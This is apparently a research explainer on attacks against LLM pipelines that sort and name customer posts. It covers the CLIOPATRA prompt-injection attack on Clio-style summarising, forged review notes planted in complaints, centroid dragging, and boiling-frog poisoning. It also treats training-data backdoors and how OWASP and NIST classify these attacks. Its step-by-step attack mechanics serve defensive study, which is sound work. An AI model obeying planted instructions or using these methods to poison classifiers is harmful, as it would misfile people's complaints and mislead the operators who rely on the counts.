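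The attacker in CLIOPATRA wanted to learn a true fact about one person rather than to misdescribe many people, as someone falsifying a taxonomy would, but one version of the attack came close to renaming a category. To get past a human reviewer, Annamalai and colleagues told the naming model to describe the cluster as requests for help with a paper on covid-19 and whatever disease the target had, although the chats had asked for a diagnosis.

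When the attacker knew five symptoms, the false description appeared with the right disease for 70% of targets on Qwen, 44% on LLaMA, 25% on Claude and 13% on Gemma. The planted chats in this version also varied in wording so that deduplication software would not remove them. These results are the best available evidence that planted text can give a category a false description.

A smaller experiment, on a system using Claude models, suggests that when the attack fails, it fails at the summarising step. The targets were 100 requests to build an app, each containing a secret access key. The planted chats got the key into the cluster summary in 56 cases. In the other 44, the short summary of the target chat had already left the key out. The naming model therefore revealed the key every time its input included it. The summarising step is less of an obstacle to someone creating a false category,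 because the planted posts can supply all the content the category needs, whatever the model keeps from other people's chats.

The steep fall in success on larger collections also matters less to a falsifier who wants a new category. CLIOPATRA failed there mostly because the planted chats and the target landed in different clusters, and a new category needs no target. The planted posts only have to clear the minimum by themselves, which in this setup takes at least 50 posts, one more than Annamalai and colleagues used.

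Taking over an existing category looks harder. In the successful runs, nearly all of the naming model's input was planted, and almost all of it carried the same instruction. If planted posts joined a category of several hundred genuine ones, the input would be mostly genuine. Nobody has tested whether a few instructions among many ordinary summaries would still control the name.

Planting more chats doesn't seem to make more of other people's chats join them. Among 100,000 chats, raising the number of planted copies from 49 to 1,000 changed the share of target chats that joined them from 36% to 33% on Qwen and from 5% to 9% on Claude.

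The attacker also had advantages that real attackers may lack, such as knowing the models and facing no human reviewers. But rehearsing the attack is cheap. The *Clio* paper includes the prompts and estimates that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

Other companies' systems have different weak points. According to Annamalai and colleagues, Microsoft's tool for studying health chats uses one model to group and summarise conversations together, so an attacker might be able to use a planted chat to tell the model directly where to put that chat. OpenAI's tool uses five classifiers, each with up to 333 fixed labels, so it has no naming step to attack. Annamalai and colleagues inferred this from published descriptions and did not attack either system.

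### The dispute over whether anyone would do this

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing. Anthropic questioned how feasible it was but accepted that such attacks pose a risk. It listed countermeasures, including better filtering of personal details and restricted access to the tool. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these will be enough without a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person.

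Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations through the tool in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an audit by a privacy lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits, and the clusters Anthropic was about to publish. They could not identify any user or find a violation of the company's privacy threat model, which sets out the attacks the system should withstand.

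In this threat model, Anthropic says that someone might plant conversations to make a topic look larger or to make a cluster appear at all, but treats this as a problem of research integrity, not privacy. It also considers planting impractical and the effort "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker would not know the researchers' question or the dates of the study, since Anthropic publishes the dates only afterwards. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight enough cluster, and get past automated and human review.

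Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit does not rule out their attack, because the auditors worked from finished clusters and planted no conversations. Anthropic also considers the person who plants conversations separately from the dishonest researcher, but a researcher, or someone who knows one, could know the study's design and plant conversations to match. The main protection left is the number of conversations the attack needs, but Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's own report for the claim that malicious actors routinely run large numbers of conversations through Claude.

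The audit is good evidence that an outsider who only reads the published clusters will struggle to identify anyone, but it provides no evidence about planted conversations. The practical obstacles Anthropic points to are real, and sampling is probably the largest. If a study sampled one conversation in a hundred, an attacker would need to plant about 5,000 to get 50 into the sample.

An ordinary complaints pipeline has few of these obstacles. It may process every post, run every week and use the same prompt each time. Customers who know this can plant posts whenever they like and try again the next week if one fails.

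### Topic models have no instructions to override

Before LLMs, many researchers sorted large collections of documents with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with probabilities. It infers both the mixtures and the topics from which words occur together. An attacker can influence an LDA model only through the choice and number of words in planted posts, because the model cannot follow commands.

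*EvaLDA* (2020) studies how to alter one document so that a chosen topic ranks higher in its mixture. Its example is a scientist who edits a paper so that the system sends it to friendly reviewers. This is the topic-model version of a label hijack, because the topics themselves stay the same. *EvaLDA* credits Mei and Zhu (2015) with the pioneering work on the other kind of attack, tampering with the documents from which the model learns its topics. That attack is closer to creating false categories. If an operator fits a new topic model to each week's posts, every planted post helps determine the topics.

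How specific a false category could be depends on the method. When van Nuenen tried LDA and the newer BERTopic on the relationship posts, both produced only two coarse clusters, because people describe very different problems in much the same words. Planted posts would need distinctive vocabulary to stand out in such a model. LLM pipelines can separate posts by what happens in them, so an attacker would have many more possible categories to target.

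### Creating a category by volume alone

Invented complaints can create a new category, as well as inflate the count of an existing one, without any prompt injection. Coordinated accounts have pushed made-up topics onto Twitter's trending lists in a similar way.

In the running example, 100 planted posts join 10,000 genuine ones. Suppose they all describe the same invented fault in a product, and the operator uses k-means to form 20 clusters with a minimum size of 50. The planted posts easily clear the minimum, but they also need a cluster of their own. K-means tries to make the total squared distance between posts and their cluster centres as small as possible. Separating two groups of *n* and *m* posts, whose centres are a distance *d* apart, reduces that total by

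*nm* / (*n* + *m*) × *d*².

For 100 planted posts that would otherwise join a group of 500 genuine ones, the reduction is about 83*d*². The algorithm could instead use the extra cluster to split a genuine group of 500 into two halves, which reduces the total by 125*e*² if the centres of the halves are a distance *e* apart. Giving the planted posts their own cluster is better when *d* is more than about 1.2 times *e*. Planted posts about a fault unlike anything else in the stream would probably meet this condition, but posts about one more late parcel probably wouldn't. Even when the condition is met, k-means may not give the planted posts their own cluster, because it starts from partly random positions and doesn't always find the best solution.

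Smaller clusters make the attack easier. If the operator aimed for an average of 50 posts per cluster, as Annamalai and colleagues did, there would be about 200 clusters, and the planted batch would be twice the size of a typical cluster. By the same formula, *d* would need to be only about 0.6 times *e*. The batch might also split in two, and one or both halves could then fall below the minimum.

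A planted cluster can also cause genuine categories to merge. K-means produces a fixed number of clusters, so if the planted posts take one of 20, only 19 remain for the genuine posts. If those posts previously covered 20 subjects with a cluster each, two subjects would now have to share a cluster. An operator might notice the new category but not realise that it caused the merge. Losing one cluster of 200 would matter much less.

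If the planted posts instead join a genuine group of 500, they may still affect its name. When a naming model reads 50 summaries from the enlarged group, about eight will be planted on average, which may be enough to change the name if they are alarming. Anthropic warns that its cluster names tend to emphasise the most concerning conversations, partly because the naming prompt favours clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. A few invented reports of injuries might therefore turn a category about faulty chargers into one about dangerous chargers. This is an inference from Anthropic's warning, which is about honest data. Nobody has measured the effect with planted posts.

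The Imperial College audit provides some evidence that repeated wording can reach a cluster's description without an injection. The auditors linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because many unrelated users' conversations contained text from the same tool, and distinctive phrases from it carried over into the description. Nobody planted these conversations, but an attacker who put the same product name or slogan in every post might get a similar result.

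Planting many posts can create a distinct cluster, but such a cluster is also easy to see, as with the spam accounts that Clio helped Anthropic find. An attacker who wants a category to pass as genuine has to make the posts similar enough to form a cluster but different enough to look like the work of separate people. Annamalai and colleagues did this partly by replacing words with synonyms, which changes the text but has little effect on the embedding.

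Minimum sizes make it even harder to plant a category, particularly if they count accounts as well as posts, as Clio's do. A batch of 100 posts from three accounts could then fall below the minimum. After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in future studies. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish alone, so a planted group below the minimum might still appear as part of a mixed category.

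An operator with less data is less able to do the same. A minimum of 150 posts per cluster would remove the planted cluster in the example, but also every smaller genuine cluster, including any early reports of a real fault.

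## How do small manipulations build up over time?

Manipulations build up only if the pipeline saves something that a planted post has changed. A language model in daily use normally has frozen weights, so reading posts doesn't change it. If each post also gets its own prompt, containing only the operator's template and that post, a post that manipulates its own label has no effect on later posts. An attacker who plants 100 posts this week and wants the same result next week has to plant another 100, though reusing text that worked may make the second attack easier.

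Carried-over state removes this protection. This state can be category names that go into later prompts, labelled posts used as examples, cluster centres, or written definitions that the pipeline keeps revising. A planted post that changes any of these can affect how the pipeline classifies posts that other people write weeks later. How far the effect can grow depends largely on whether genuine posts undo it. The clearest measurements of gradual attacks come from network security, so applying them to taxonomies takes some inference.

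### A planted name on the category list

In sequential discovery, suppose a planted name gets onto the topic list early in a week of 10,000 genuine posts. The model then processes nearly all of those posts with that name on the list. If it assigns one in a hundred of them to the planted name, the attacker gains about 100 genuine posts, as many as the planted batch in the running example. If the operator keeps the list for the following week, the attacker gains roughly another 100 without doing anything.

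Many posts could plausibly be filed under such a name. Van Nuenen describes a post by a 19-year-old whose boyfriend insisted on spending every weekend with his family, though he knew large groups made her severely anxious. Four models each filed it under a different topic: boundary violations, unequal effort, family disapproval of a partner, and family conflict. A planted topic called "controlling partners" might have been a fifth reasonable choice.

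Experiments on typed decision models suggest that the names of options strongly affect which one a model chooses. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, swapped the definitions of two options and changed nothing else. For example, the definition saying that a human should inspect a case might move from "yes" to "no". A model that relies on the definitions should then return the other name, while one that relies on the names returns the same name as before and so makes the opposite decision.

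On 1,200 questions with the names "yes" and "no", the swap changed 76.9% of the decisions made by Laya, a model with public weights. With the names 0 and 1, it changed only 6.5%. The figures for Jev were 32.5% and 2.1%. Repeating a run changed at most 1.33% of Jev's decisions, so randomness explains little of the effect.

Sun and colleagues also tested Laya on 683 questions with three to 16 options, which is closer to choosing from a taxonomy. Laya got 56.4% right with the original names. Giving each name the definition of its neighbour changed 79.7% of the decisions and cut accuracy to 15.5%. Replacing the names with letters, which left Laya with only the definitions to go by, cut accuracy to 27.8%.

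The cause seems to be that the model's input includes the name. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) compared Laya with VON, a similar open model whose software passes it only the definitions. VON gave the same answers whatever the names were. Adding the names to VON's input lowered its accuracy from 85.1% to 22.8% on options whose names contradicted their definitions. Removing the names from Laya's input stopped them from affecting its answers. Neither change altered the models' weights.

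Azizi and colleagues found the same preference in general language models, at least when software compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option's name. The finding is therefore relevant beyond typed decision models. But van Nuenen's models wrote out a topic name instead, so the effect may be weaker or stronger there.

None of these experiments used a name that an attacker had planted, so the claim that such a name would steer later posts is inferred. The inference is fairly safe for sequential discovery, because the model has to return a name from the list. Software therefore can't leave the names out, and a bare list has no definitions that might correct a misleading name. The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Even among pairs of names with opposite meanings, the swap changed between 4.2% and 32.5% of Jev's decisions. Random strings had hardly any effect, so an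 attacker would need a name that already means something to the model.

Rewriting a category's definition may also fail to repair it. Suppose planted posts have changed its name from "faulty chargers" to "dangerous chargers", and the operator then limits the definition to reports of injuries. If the model relies mainly on the name, it may keep putting complaints about chargers that merely get warm in that category.

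### Stored examples

Some pipelines save posts they have labelled and use them as demonstrations (worked examples in the prompt). When a new post arrives, software finds the most similar saved posts and places them, with their labels, before the new one. The model can then label the new post the same way.

Suppose an attacker uses injected text to make the pipeline label ten posts about slow refunds as fraud and save them as examples. The prompt for the next genuine complaint about a slow refund may then include several of these examples. Forged claims of an earlier decision were among the most effective fixed texts in *JevBreak*, and here the pipeline really did make the earlier decision. If the pipeline saves whole posts, the injected text goes into later prompts too. If the model follows the examples, it labels the genuine complaint as fraud and the pipeline saves that as another example,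 so the error can keep spreading after the attacker stops.

This account follows from the design, but the available experimental evidence is less alarming. Sun and colleagues cite a test by Krishna Kumar (2025) of eight language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight tasks. When the demonstrations inverted the meanings of the labels, the models never adopted the new meanings and kept to the ordinary ones. A handful of planted examples is therefore unlikely to make a small model treat "delivery" as a word for fraud.

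The result is less reassuring about posts on the border between two categories. A slow refund could reasonably count as poor service or as fraud, so a planted example needs only a slight influence to change the label, and inverted labels don't test that. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that smaller models tend to stick to the ordinary meanings of label words. Larger models may follow planted examples more readily.

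### Dragging a cluster centre

An operator who groups posts by similarity may save the cluster centres, assign next week's posts to them, and then update each centre using the posts assigned to it. A planted post that joins a cluster therefore moves the cluster's centre slightly and changes which posts join it next.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how far an attacker can use small manipulations to shift a detector that learns what normal web traffic looks like. The detector accepts anything within a fixed distance *r* of a centre, updates the centre with whatever it accepts, and ignores the rest. For a taxonomy, the accepted items would be the posts in one category.

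A post outside the radius has no effect on the centre, and a post close to the centre hardly moves it. The attacker therefore does best by planting a post right at the edge, in the direction they want the centre to move. The edge moves with the centre, so the next planted post can go a little further out.

If the centre is the average of a window of *n* posts, each new post has a weight of 1/*n*. A planted post at distance *r* thus moves the centre by *r*/*n*, and *i* planted posts in a row move it by

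*i* × *r*/*n*.

This holds when the software replaces an average post each time, and it holds on average when the software replaces a random one. In simulations, the centre also moved in proportion to the number of planted points when the software replaced the saved post most similar to the new one, even though this keeps the window varied. With many dimensions, the centre moved faster than under the simple rule, and text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions.

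A growing archive, which keeps every accepted post, behaves differently. The first planted post has a weight of about 1/*n*, but each later one counts for less because the archive has grown. Adding up the shrinking steps gives a total movement of at most

*r* × ln(1 + *i*/*n*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies both formulas to a category that starts with 500 posts. The last column applies when genuine posts keep arriving as well.

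| Distance the centre moves | Planted posts needed, window of 500 | Planted posts needed, growing archive | Share of accepted posts needed amid genuine ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 *r* | 50 | 53 | 9.1% |
| 0.2 *r* | 100 | 111 | 16.7% |
| 0.5 *r* | 250 | 324 | 33.3% |
| 1 *r* | 500 | 859 | 50% |
| 2 *r* | 1,000 | 3,195 | 66.7% |

The archive offers almost no extra protection against small movements, but the number of planted posts needed for large ones grows exponentially with the distance. An archive also responds slowly to real changes in what people write about, which is why people usually choose a window instead.

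### Genuine posts pull the centre back

The first two columns of numbers assume that only the attacker is posting. In practice, genuine posts keep arriving around the original centre. If the centre has moved a distance *d*, each genuine post pulls it back by *d*/*n* on average. Let *v* be the attacker's share of the accepted posts. The average movement per post is then

*v* × *r*/*n* − (1 − *v*) × *d*/*n*.

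The pull from genuine posts grows with *d*, while the attacker's push stays the same. The two balance at

*d* = *r* × *v*/(1 − *v*),

and the centre stops there however long the attack lasts.

In the running example, 100 planted posts join 500 genuine ones in a category each week, so *v* is 1/6 and the drift levels off at 0.2 *r*. With a window of 500 posts, the centre has moved about 0.13 *r* after one week, 0.17 *r* after two and almost 0.2 *r* after four. Moving it by a full radius would require half of all accepted posts to be planted, or 500 a week. By the same reasoning, a growing archive has the same limit but takes longer to reach it.

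This attacker gains little by moving the planted posts outward with the centre. If all the posts stayed at the original edge, the drift would stop at *v* × *r*, or about 0.17 *r*. Following the centre raises that to 0.2 *r*. For an attacker who writes half of the accepted posts, the same tactic doubles the drift, from 0.5 *r* to a full radius. Gradual dragging therefore mainly helps an attacker who already dominates a category.

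Small categories are easy to dominate. If the same 100 posts join a category with 50 genuine posts, *v* is 2/3 and the formula gives a limit of 2*r*. The real drift could be larger, because the formula assumes that the software accepts every genuine post throughout the attack. Once the centre has moved far enough, some genuine posts fall outside the radius and no longer pull the centre back.

Kloft and Laskov deal with this by having the detector return to a safe earlier state if it rejects too much genuine traffic. Under their formula, a ceiling of 0.5% on wrongly rejected items raises the limit in the running example only from 0.2 *r* to 0.206 *r*, and a ceiling of 5% raises it to 0.26 *r*. A pipeline has no such safeguard unless the operator adds one.

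Their other assumptions mostly favour the attacker, who knows where the centre is and can place an item exactly at the edge. Someone writing a complaint has to guess how an embedding model will represent it, and in a system like Clio, another model summarises the text first. They also assume a fixed radius, and the published version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* warns that adjusting it automatically would open another way to attack the detector.

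The formula worked well on real data. Kloft and Laskov used 2,950 recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks lay between 0.06 and 0.18 *r* outside the boundary, so by the formula an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They simulated one of the hardest attacks, with a predicted share of 15.2%, and it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. An attacker with one sixth of the traffic, as in the running example, should have succeeded with all 20.

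But a drift of 0.2 *r* is enough to reclassify only items that are already close to the boundary. In a taxonomy, complaints about rude staff would stay where they were, but complaints about slow refunds might move into a category for slow deliveries, and the category's name would probably still look right.

K-means, unlike the detector, has no fixed radius, and the boundary between two clusters lies halfway between their centres. If one centre moves 0.2 *r* towards its neighbour, the boundary moves 0.1 *r*. The genuine posts that the cluster captures from its neighbour would pull its centre further in the attacker's direction, and any posts it loses on the far side would no longer hold the centre back. The limit of *r* × *v*/(1 − *v*) is therefore a rough guide for k-means, not a guarantee. Nobody seems to have measured the drift on a live taxonomy.

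When the planted posts stop, a centre with a short window recovers by itself. With 500 genuine posts a week and a window of 500 posts, a drift of 0.2 *r* falls to about 0.07 *r* after one week and about 0.03 *r* after two. A centre averaged over a growing archive recovers much more slowly, because the planted posts stay in the average.

### The boiling frog

Gradual poisoning can also hide the attack. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested this on data from Abilene, an American research network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main ways measurements vary together. It learned the normal patterns from one week's traffic and raised an alarm the following week when traffic didn't fit them.

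The attacker wanted to flood a victim with traffic without setting off the alarm. First, they added irregular bursts of extra traffic along the same route, so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal. On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. After a week of extra traffic averaging 4% on the affected links, it missed about 8%. After a week averaging 10%, it missed 24%.

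*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes a gradual poisoning attack, called the boiling frog, in which the attacker adds more traffic each week. A 5% increase each week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of going undetected. Before learning from each week's traffic, the detector removed anything it had flagged. Poison could still get through because each week's addition only had to look normal compared with the week before, which already included the earlier additions. Gradual poisoning could raise the miss rate as high as the faster attacks did, with far less added traffic but over a longer time.

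*BEBP* (2018) describes a similar attack on other intrusion detectors. The attacker sends items that the current model accepts but that lie close to its boundary. When the operator retrains the model on them, the boundary shifts, and the attacker repeats the process from there.

Some self-updating systems are harder to shift. In *ANTIDOTE*, switching the detector to statistics less affected by extreme values made it much more resistant to poisoning. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) also reports that detectors for industrial control systems can resist such poisoning. Those detectors used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal signals and raises an alarm when it reproduces one badly. In those tests, the poisoned signals were added to the existing training data without replacing any of it. This resembles a growing archive and may partly explain why the attacks had limited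 success.

A pipeline that compares each week's count only with the saved count from the week before has the same weakness as the detector that Rubinstein and colleagues attacked. If an attacker adds 20 more planted posts each week, a category of 500 posts grows by about 4% a week and reaches 600 after five weeks. A warning triggered by a weekly rise of 10% would never go off, although it would have caught a jump from 500 to 600 in a single week.

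### Definitions that follow recent posts

EvoTaxo, the system for streams of posts, can revise the definition and cues it saves for each category. When Li and colleagues removed the saved definitions and cues in the test on opiate posts, the taxonomy shrank from 25 nodes to 14, and the share of posts that fit no category rose from 22% to 28%. The saved wording therefore affects both which categories exist and how well posts fit them.

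An attacker could try to stretch a definition in stages. In the first month, planted posts might complain about late parcels and ask for the delivery fee back, which could add delivery refunds to the cues for the late-delivery category. Posts in the second month could ask for a full refund because of a delay, and posts in the third could mention the delay only in passing. By then, the model might be filing most refund disputes under late deliveries. As in the boiling frog attack, each batch only has to be convincing under the definition as the previous batch left it. The model that first reviews a proposed change is given the current taxonomy, but the procedure as described doesn't give it the original definition for comparison.

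Genuine posts also don't correct a definition the way they limit the drift of a cluster centre. When a genuine post fits a category, EvoTaxo files it without changing the definition, so 500 ordinary complaints about late parcels do nothing to restore the old wording. Restoring it would take the usual ten similar proposals and two reviews. The attacker has to meet the same minimum but can write posts to do so, whereas genuine customers are just describing their problems.

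In theory, stretching a definition therefore takes far fewer planted posts than moving a centre. Three stages of ten planted posts each might be enough if every post produced the right proposal and every proposal passed review. Neither condition has been tested, and the reviewing models might well reject a change that made two categories overlap. But if a stretched definition passes review, it stays in every later prompt until a person or another accepted revision changes it.

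## How does this differ from poisoning a model's training data?

Poisoning the training data changes the model's weights, while a planted post changes only the model's input. During training, software compares the model's prediction for an example with the desired answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. An attacker who gets false examples into the training data therefore changes the weights, and the finished model uses those changed weights on every text it processes.

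| | Planted post, nothing saved | Planted post that changes carried-over state | Training-time poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One label and the counts that include it | Topic names, definitions, stored examples or cluster centres | The model's weights |
| When the effect appears | When the model reads the post | From the next post or the next run | After the next training run, and sometimes only when a trigger appears |
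| Items needed | One per label | One to several hundred, depending on the design | Roughly 100 to 3,000 in the text experiments below |
| Whom else it affects | Only people who rely on the counts | Everyone whose posts go through the same pipeline | Everyone who uses the model |
| How to find it | Read the post | Compare the saved state with an earlier copy | Look for the trigger, or for errors on one kind of text |
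| How to undo it | Delete the post and its label | Restore the saved state and relabel the affected posts | Retrain on clean data |

Poisoning a general-purpose model is slow because someone who plants text on public web pages has to wait for a developer to collect those pages and train a new model, and then for the operator to adopt that model. A forged review note in a complaint works the same afternoon the attacker submits it.

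Ordinary testing can miss poisoned weights. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, an overview by a security vendor, describes a 2025 medical study that replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation. The poisoned models, which had 1.3 billion parameters, produced 7.2% more harmful completions but still matched clean ones on standard benchmarks.

### What 250 poisoned documents did

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the percentage of training data an attacker controls hardly matters. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage, which would make large models harder to poison because developers train them on more text. The paper came mainly from researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

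The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, but also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They used three random seeds for each setting, which made 72 models in total.

The team tried to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

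The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning is closer to how an operator would build a classifier. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the trigger worked.

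These results do not show that the attack would work on a model that people use. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviours would take more documents. In another experiment, a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Vectra AI had found no replication of the study by August 2026.

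The gibberish backdoor would also do little to help an attacker change a taxonomy. With a closed label set, the model would still have to return a valid label, and the attacker probably couldn't predict which one. An older result is more relevant. According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues (2023) needed as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model treat words of their choice as negative.

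### ProAttack and correctly labelled poison

One kind of poisoning is easy to mistake for prompt injection because the trigger for its backdoor is a prompt. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023) describes such an attack, ProAttack, on text classifiers. The attacker puts a special prompt around some training examples from one class and an ordinary prompt around all the other examples, leaving every label correct. Someone then trains a classifier on the mixture, using a language model such as GPT-Neo with an added layer that gives a probability for each class. The classifier learns to associate the special prompt with the chosen class.

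ProAttack assumes that the attacker can write the prompt around part of the training set and reuse it on the text they want misclassified. People who only write posts can do neither, because the operator writes the prompt template. A contractor who prepares the training data might be able to write the training prompts. The special prompt should also have no particular effect on a model that hasn't trained on it, whereas a forged review note works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

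If the operator trains a classifier on incoming posts, a poster can try to poison it by repeating one sentence, called a trigger, in many posts that really do belong to the same category. The classifier may then treat the sentence as a sign of that category wherever it appears. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) tested four such attacks, including one that inserts a sentence, on classifiers of film reviews and hate speech. To make the attacks stronger, they put the triggers in examples that a model misclassified or classified with low confidence. An outsider could write such examples fairly easily, since many honest posts fall between two categories.

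### Where OWASP and NIST draw the line

The two best-known classifications of attacks separate prompt injection from poisoning, but neither has an obvious place for a pipeline's carried-over state.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on generative models partly by what the attacker can control. An attacker who controls training data can poison the model, while one who controls resources the model reads during use, such as documents and web pages, can carry out indirect prompt injection. A planted post that only changes its own label clearly belongs in the second group.

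The state a pipeline carries over can be open to both poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues class attacks on malware-clustering software as poisoning, along with attacks on detectors with a moving centre, like the one Kloft and Laskov analysed. But they class tampering with a searchable document store as indirect prompt injection. Such stores are used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. A pipeline that retrieves stored examples works in much the same way. Under this scheme, one planted post could therefore be both poisoning, because it moves a cluster centre, and injection, because it becomes a stored example.

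A definition that the pipeline has rewritten fits even less well. It resembles a resource because the model reads it while in use, but the attacker never edits it. The operator's own model writes the new definition based on posts that include the attacker's.

The 2025 list from OWASP, the software security organisation, has similar gaps. Its first entry is prompt injection. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers tampering with data for pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding, and a separate entry covers weaknesses in stored embeddings and RAG. The poisoning entry also lists prompt injection as one way to insert misleading data, so poisoning and prompt injection overlap. As one countermeasure, OWASP suggests keeping information from users in a database of embeddings, where the operator can correct it without retraining the model. This makes mistakes easier to undo, but the database persists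 between runs and a planted post can change it.

OWASP replaced the list in August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the prompt injection entry now includes injections saved to a model's memory or a RAG store, where they affect every later use. The entry therefore covers a stored post that contains a command. It is less clear whether it covers a misleading topic name, which gives no command, or a cluster centre, which contains no text.

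MITRE ATLAS, another catalogue of attacks on AI systems, comes closer. Vectra AI reports that ATLAS has separate entries for poisoning training data, RAG data and an AI agent's context, and groups all three under the attacker's aim of lasting access. A pipeline's saved topic names and examples are most like RAG data.

RAG experiments also suggest that an attack on saved text may need very few items. According to Vectra AI's summary of *PoisonedRAG*, five malicious texts per question, in a store of millions, were enough to control the answer 90% of the time. The software retrieves only the texts most relevant to each question, so the planted ones appear alongside only a handful of others. A pipeline that looks up similar past posts could be vulnerable in the same way, though its categories may be harder to control than the answer to a single question.

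These gaps matter if an operator uses the lists to divide up the work. One team might check incoming posts for injections and another might check training data for poison, while nobody is responsible for the topic names and definitions saved between runs.

### When a hijacked label becomes training data

Running an LLM on every post can be expensive, so an operator might have the LLM label a few weeks of posts and use them to train a smaller, cheaper classifier. Anyone who can write a post can then supply a training example.

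Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in malware detection. Attackers can submit files to a shared database, but antivirus software or some other outside tool labels them, which makes poisoning harder. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) compares attacks using false and correct labels on a sentiment classifier. With false labels, fewer than 300 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked every time, but the attack took close to 3,000 when the labels had to be correct.

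An LLM labeller weakens this protection, because an attacker can sometimes control the label through the text of a planted post. Each success gives the attacker a falsely labelled training example, which poisons a model more efficiently than a correctly labelled one. This is an inference from separate experiments, since the researchers in the sentiment test changed the labels themselves.

Suppose a customer complains about a slow refund and adds a forged note saying that an agent has already assigned the complaint to the fraud category.

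1. The LLM labels the post as fraud. Deleting the post and its label at this stage would undo the attack.
2. The pipeline saves the post and the label in the training set.
3. Training adjusts the small classifier's weights to make "fraud" more probable for this text. Nothing in the data separates the slow refund from the forged note as the reason for the label, so the classifier may come to associate both with fraud.
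4. The small classifier takes over from the LLM. Later complaints about slow refunds are now slightly more likely to count as fraud, as are posts on any subject that repeat the note's wording. Deleting the original post no longer helps, because its influence is in the weights.
5. The operator retrains the classifier on its own labels. Any genuine complaints that it wrongly labelled as fraud become training examples. Honest customers wrote them, so a search for planted text will not find them.

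One such post among 10,000 would have almost no effect at the third step, but a batch could matter. Suppose 100 planted posts about slow refunds are all labelled fraud, and the week's genuine posts include 60 about slow refunds, all labelled correctly. The training set then contains 160 posts about slow refunds, 62.5% of them labelled fraud. A classifier that follows the majority will put the next week's 60 genuine complaints under fraud.

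The later effect depends on whether the classifier or the LLM labels the new posts. If the classifier labels them and the operator adds the results to the training set, the share labelled as fraud rises to 73% after one week and 79% after two, with no further planted posts. If the LLM labels them correctly, the share falls to 45% after one week, and the classifier recovers when the operator next retrains it.

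Real classifiers don't simply follow the majority, and the example assumes that every hijack works. On the most resistant models, only a few of the 100 would succeed, and the 60 honest labels would outweigh them. But research supports the basic point that an attacker can concentrate on a small subject. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on one slice of the data. For text, these attacks rely on false labels, and the number of examples they need is proportional to the size of the slice. Such an attack barely changes overall accuracy. If the classifier gets all 60 complaints wrong in a week of 10,000 posts, its accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points.

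Training on guessed labels was a known weakness before operators used LLMs for labelling. In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a small labelled dataset and a large unlabelled one, using labels that the software guesses for the unlabelled examples. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021), Nicholas Carlini showed that controlling 0.1% of the unlabelled data is enough for an attack. Earlier attacks with the same goal on fully labelled data, using only correct labels, had needed 1%. He also found that existing defences against poisoning were poorly suited to this problem. His experiments used images, so the percentages may not apply to posts, but 0.1% of a stream of 10,000 posts would be ten.

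### Spam filters and user reports

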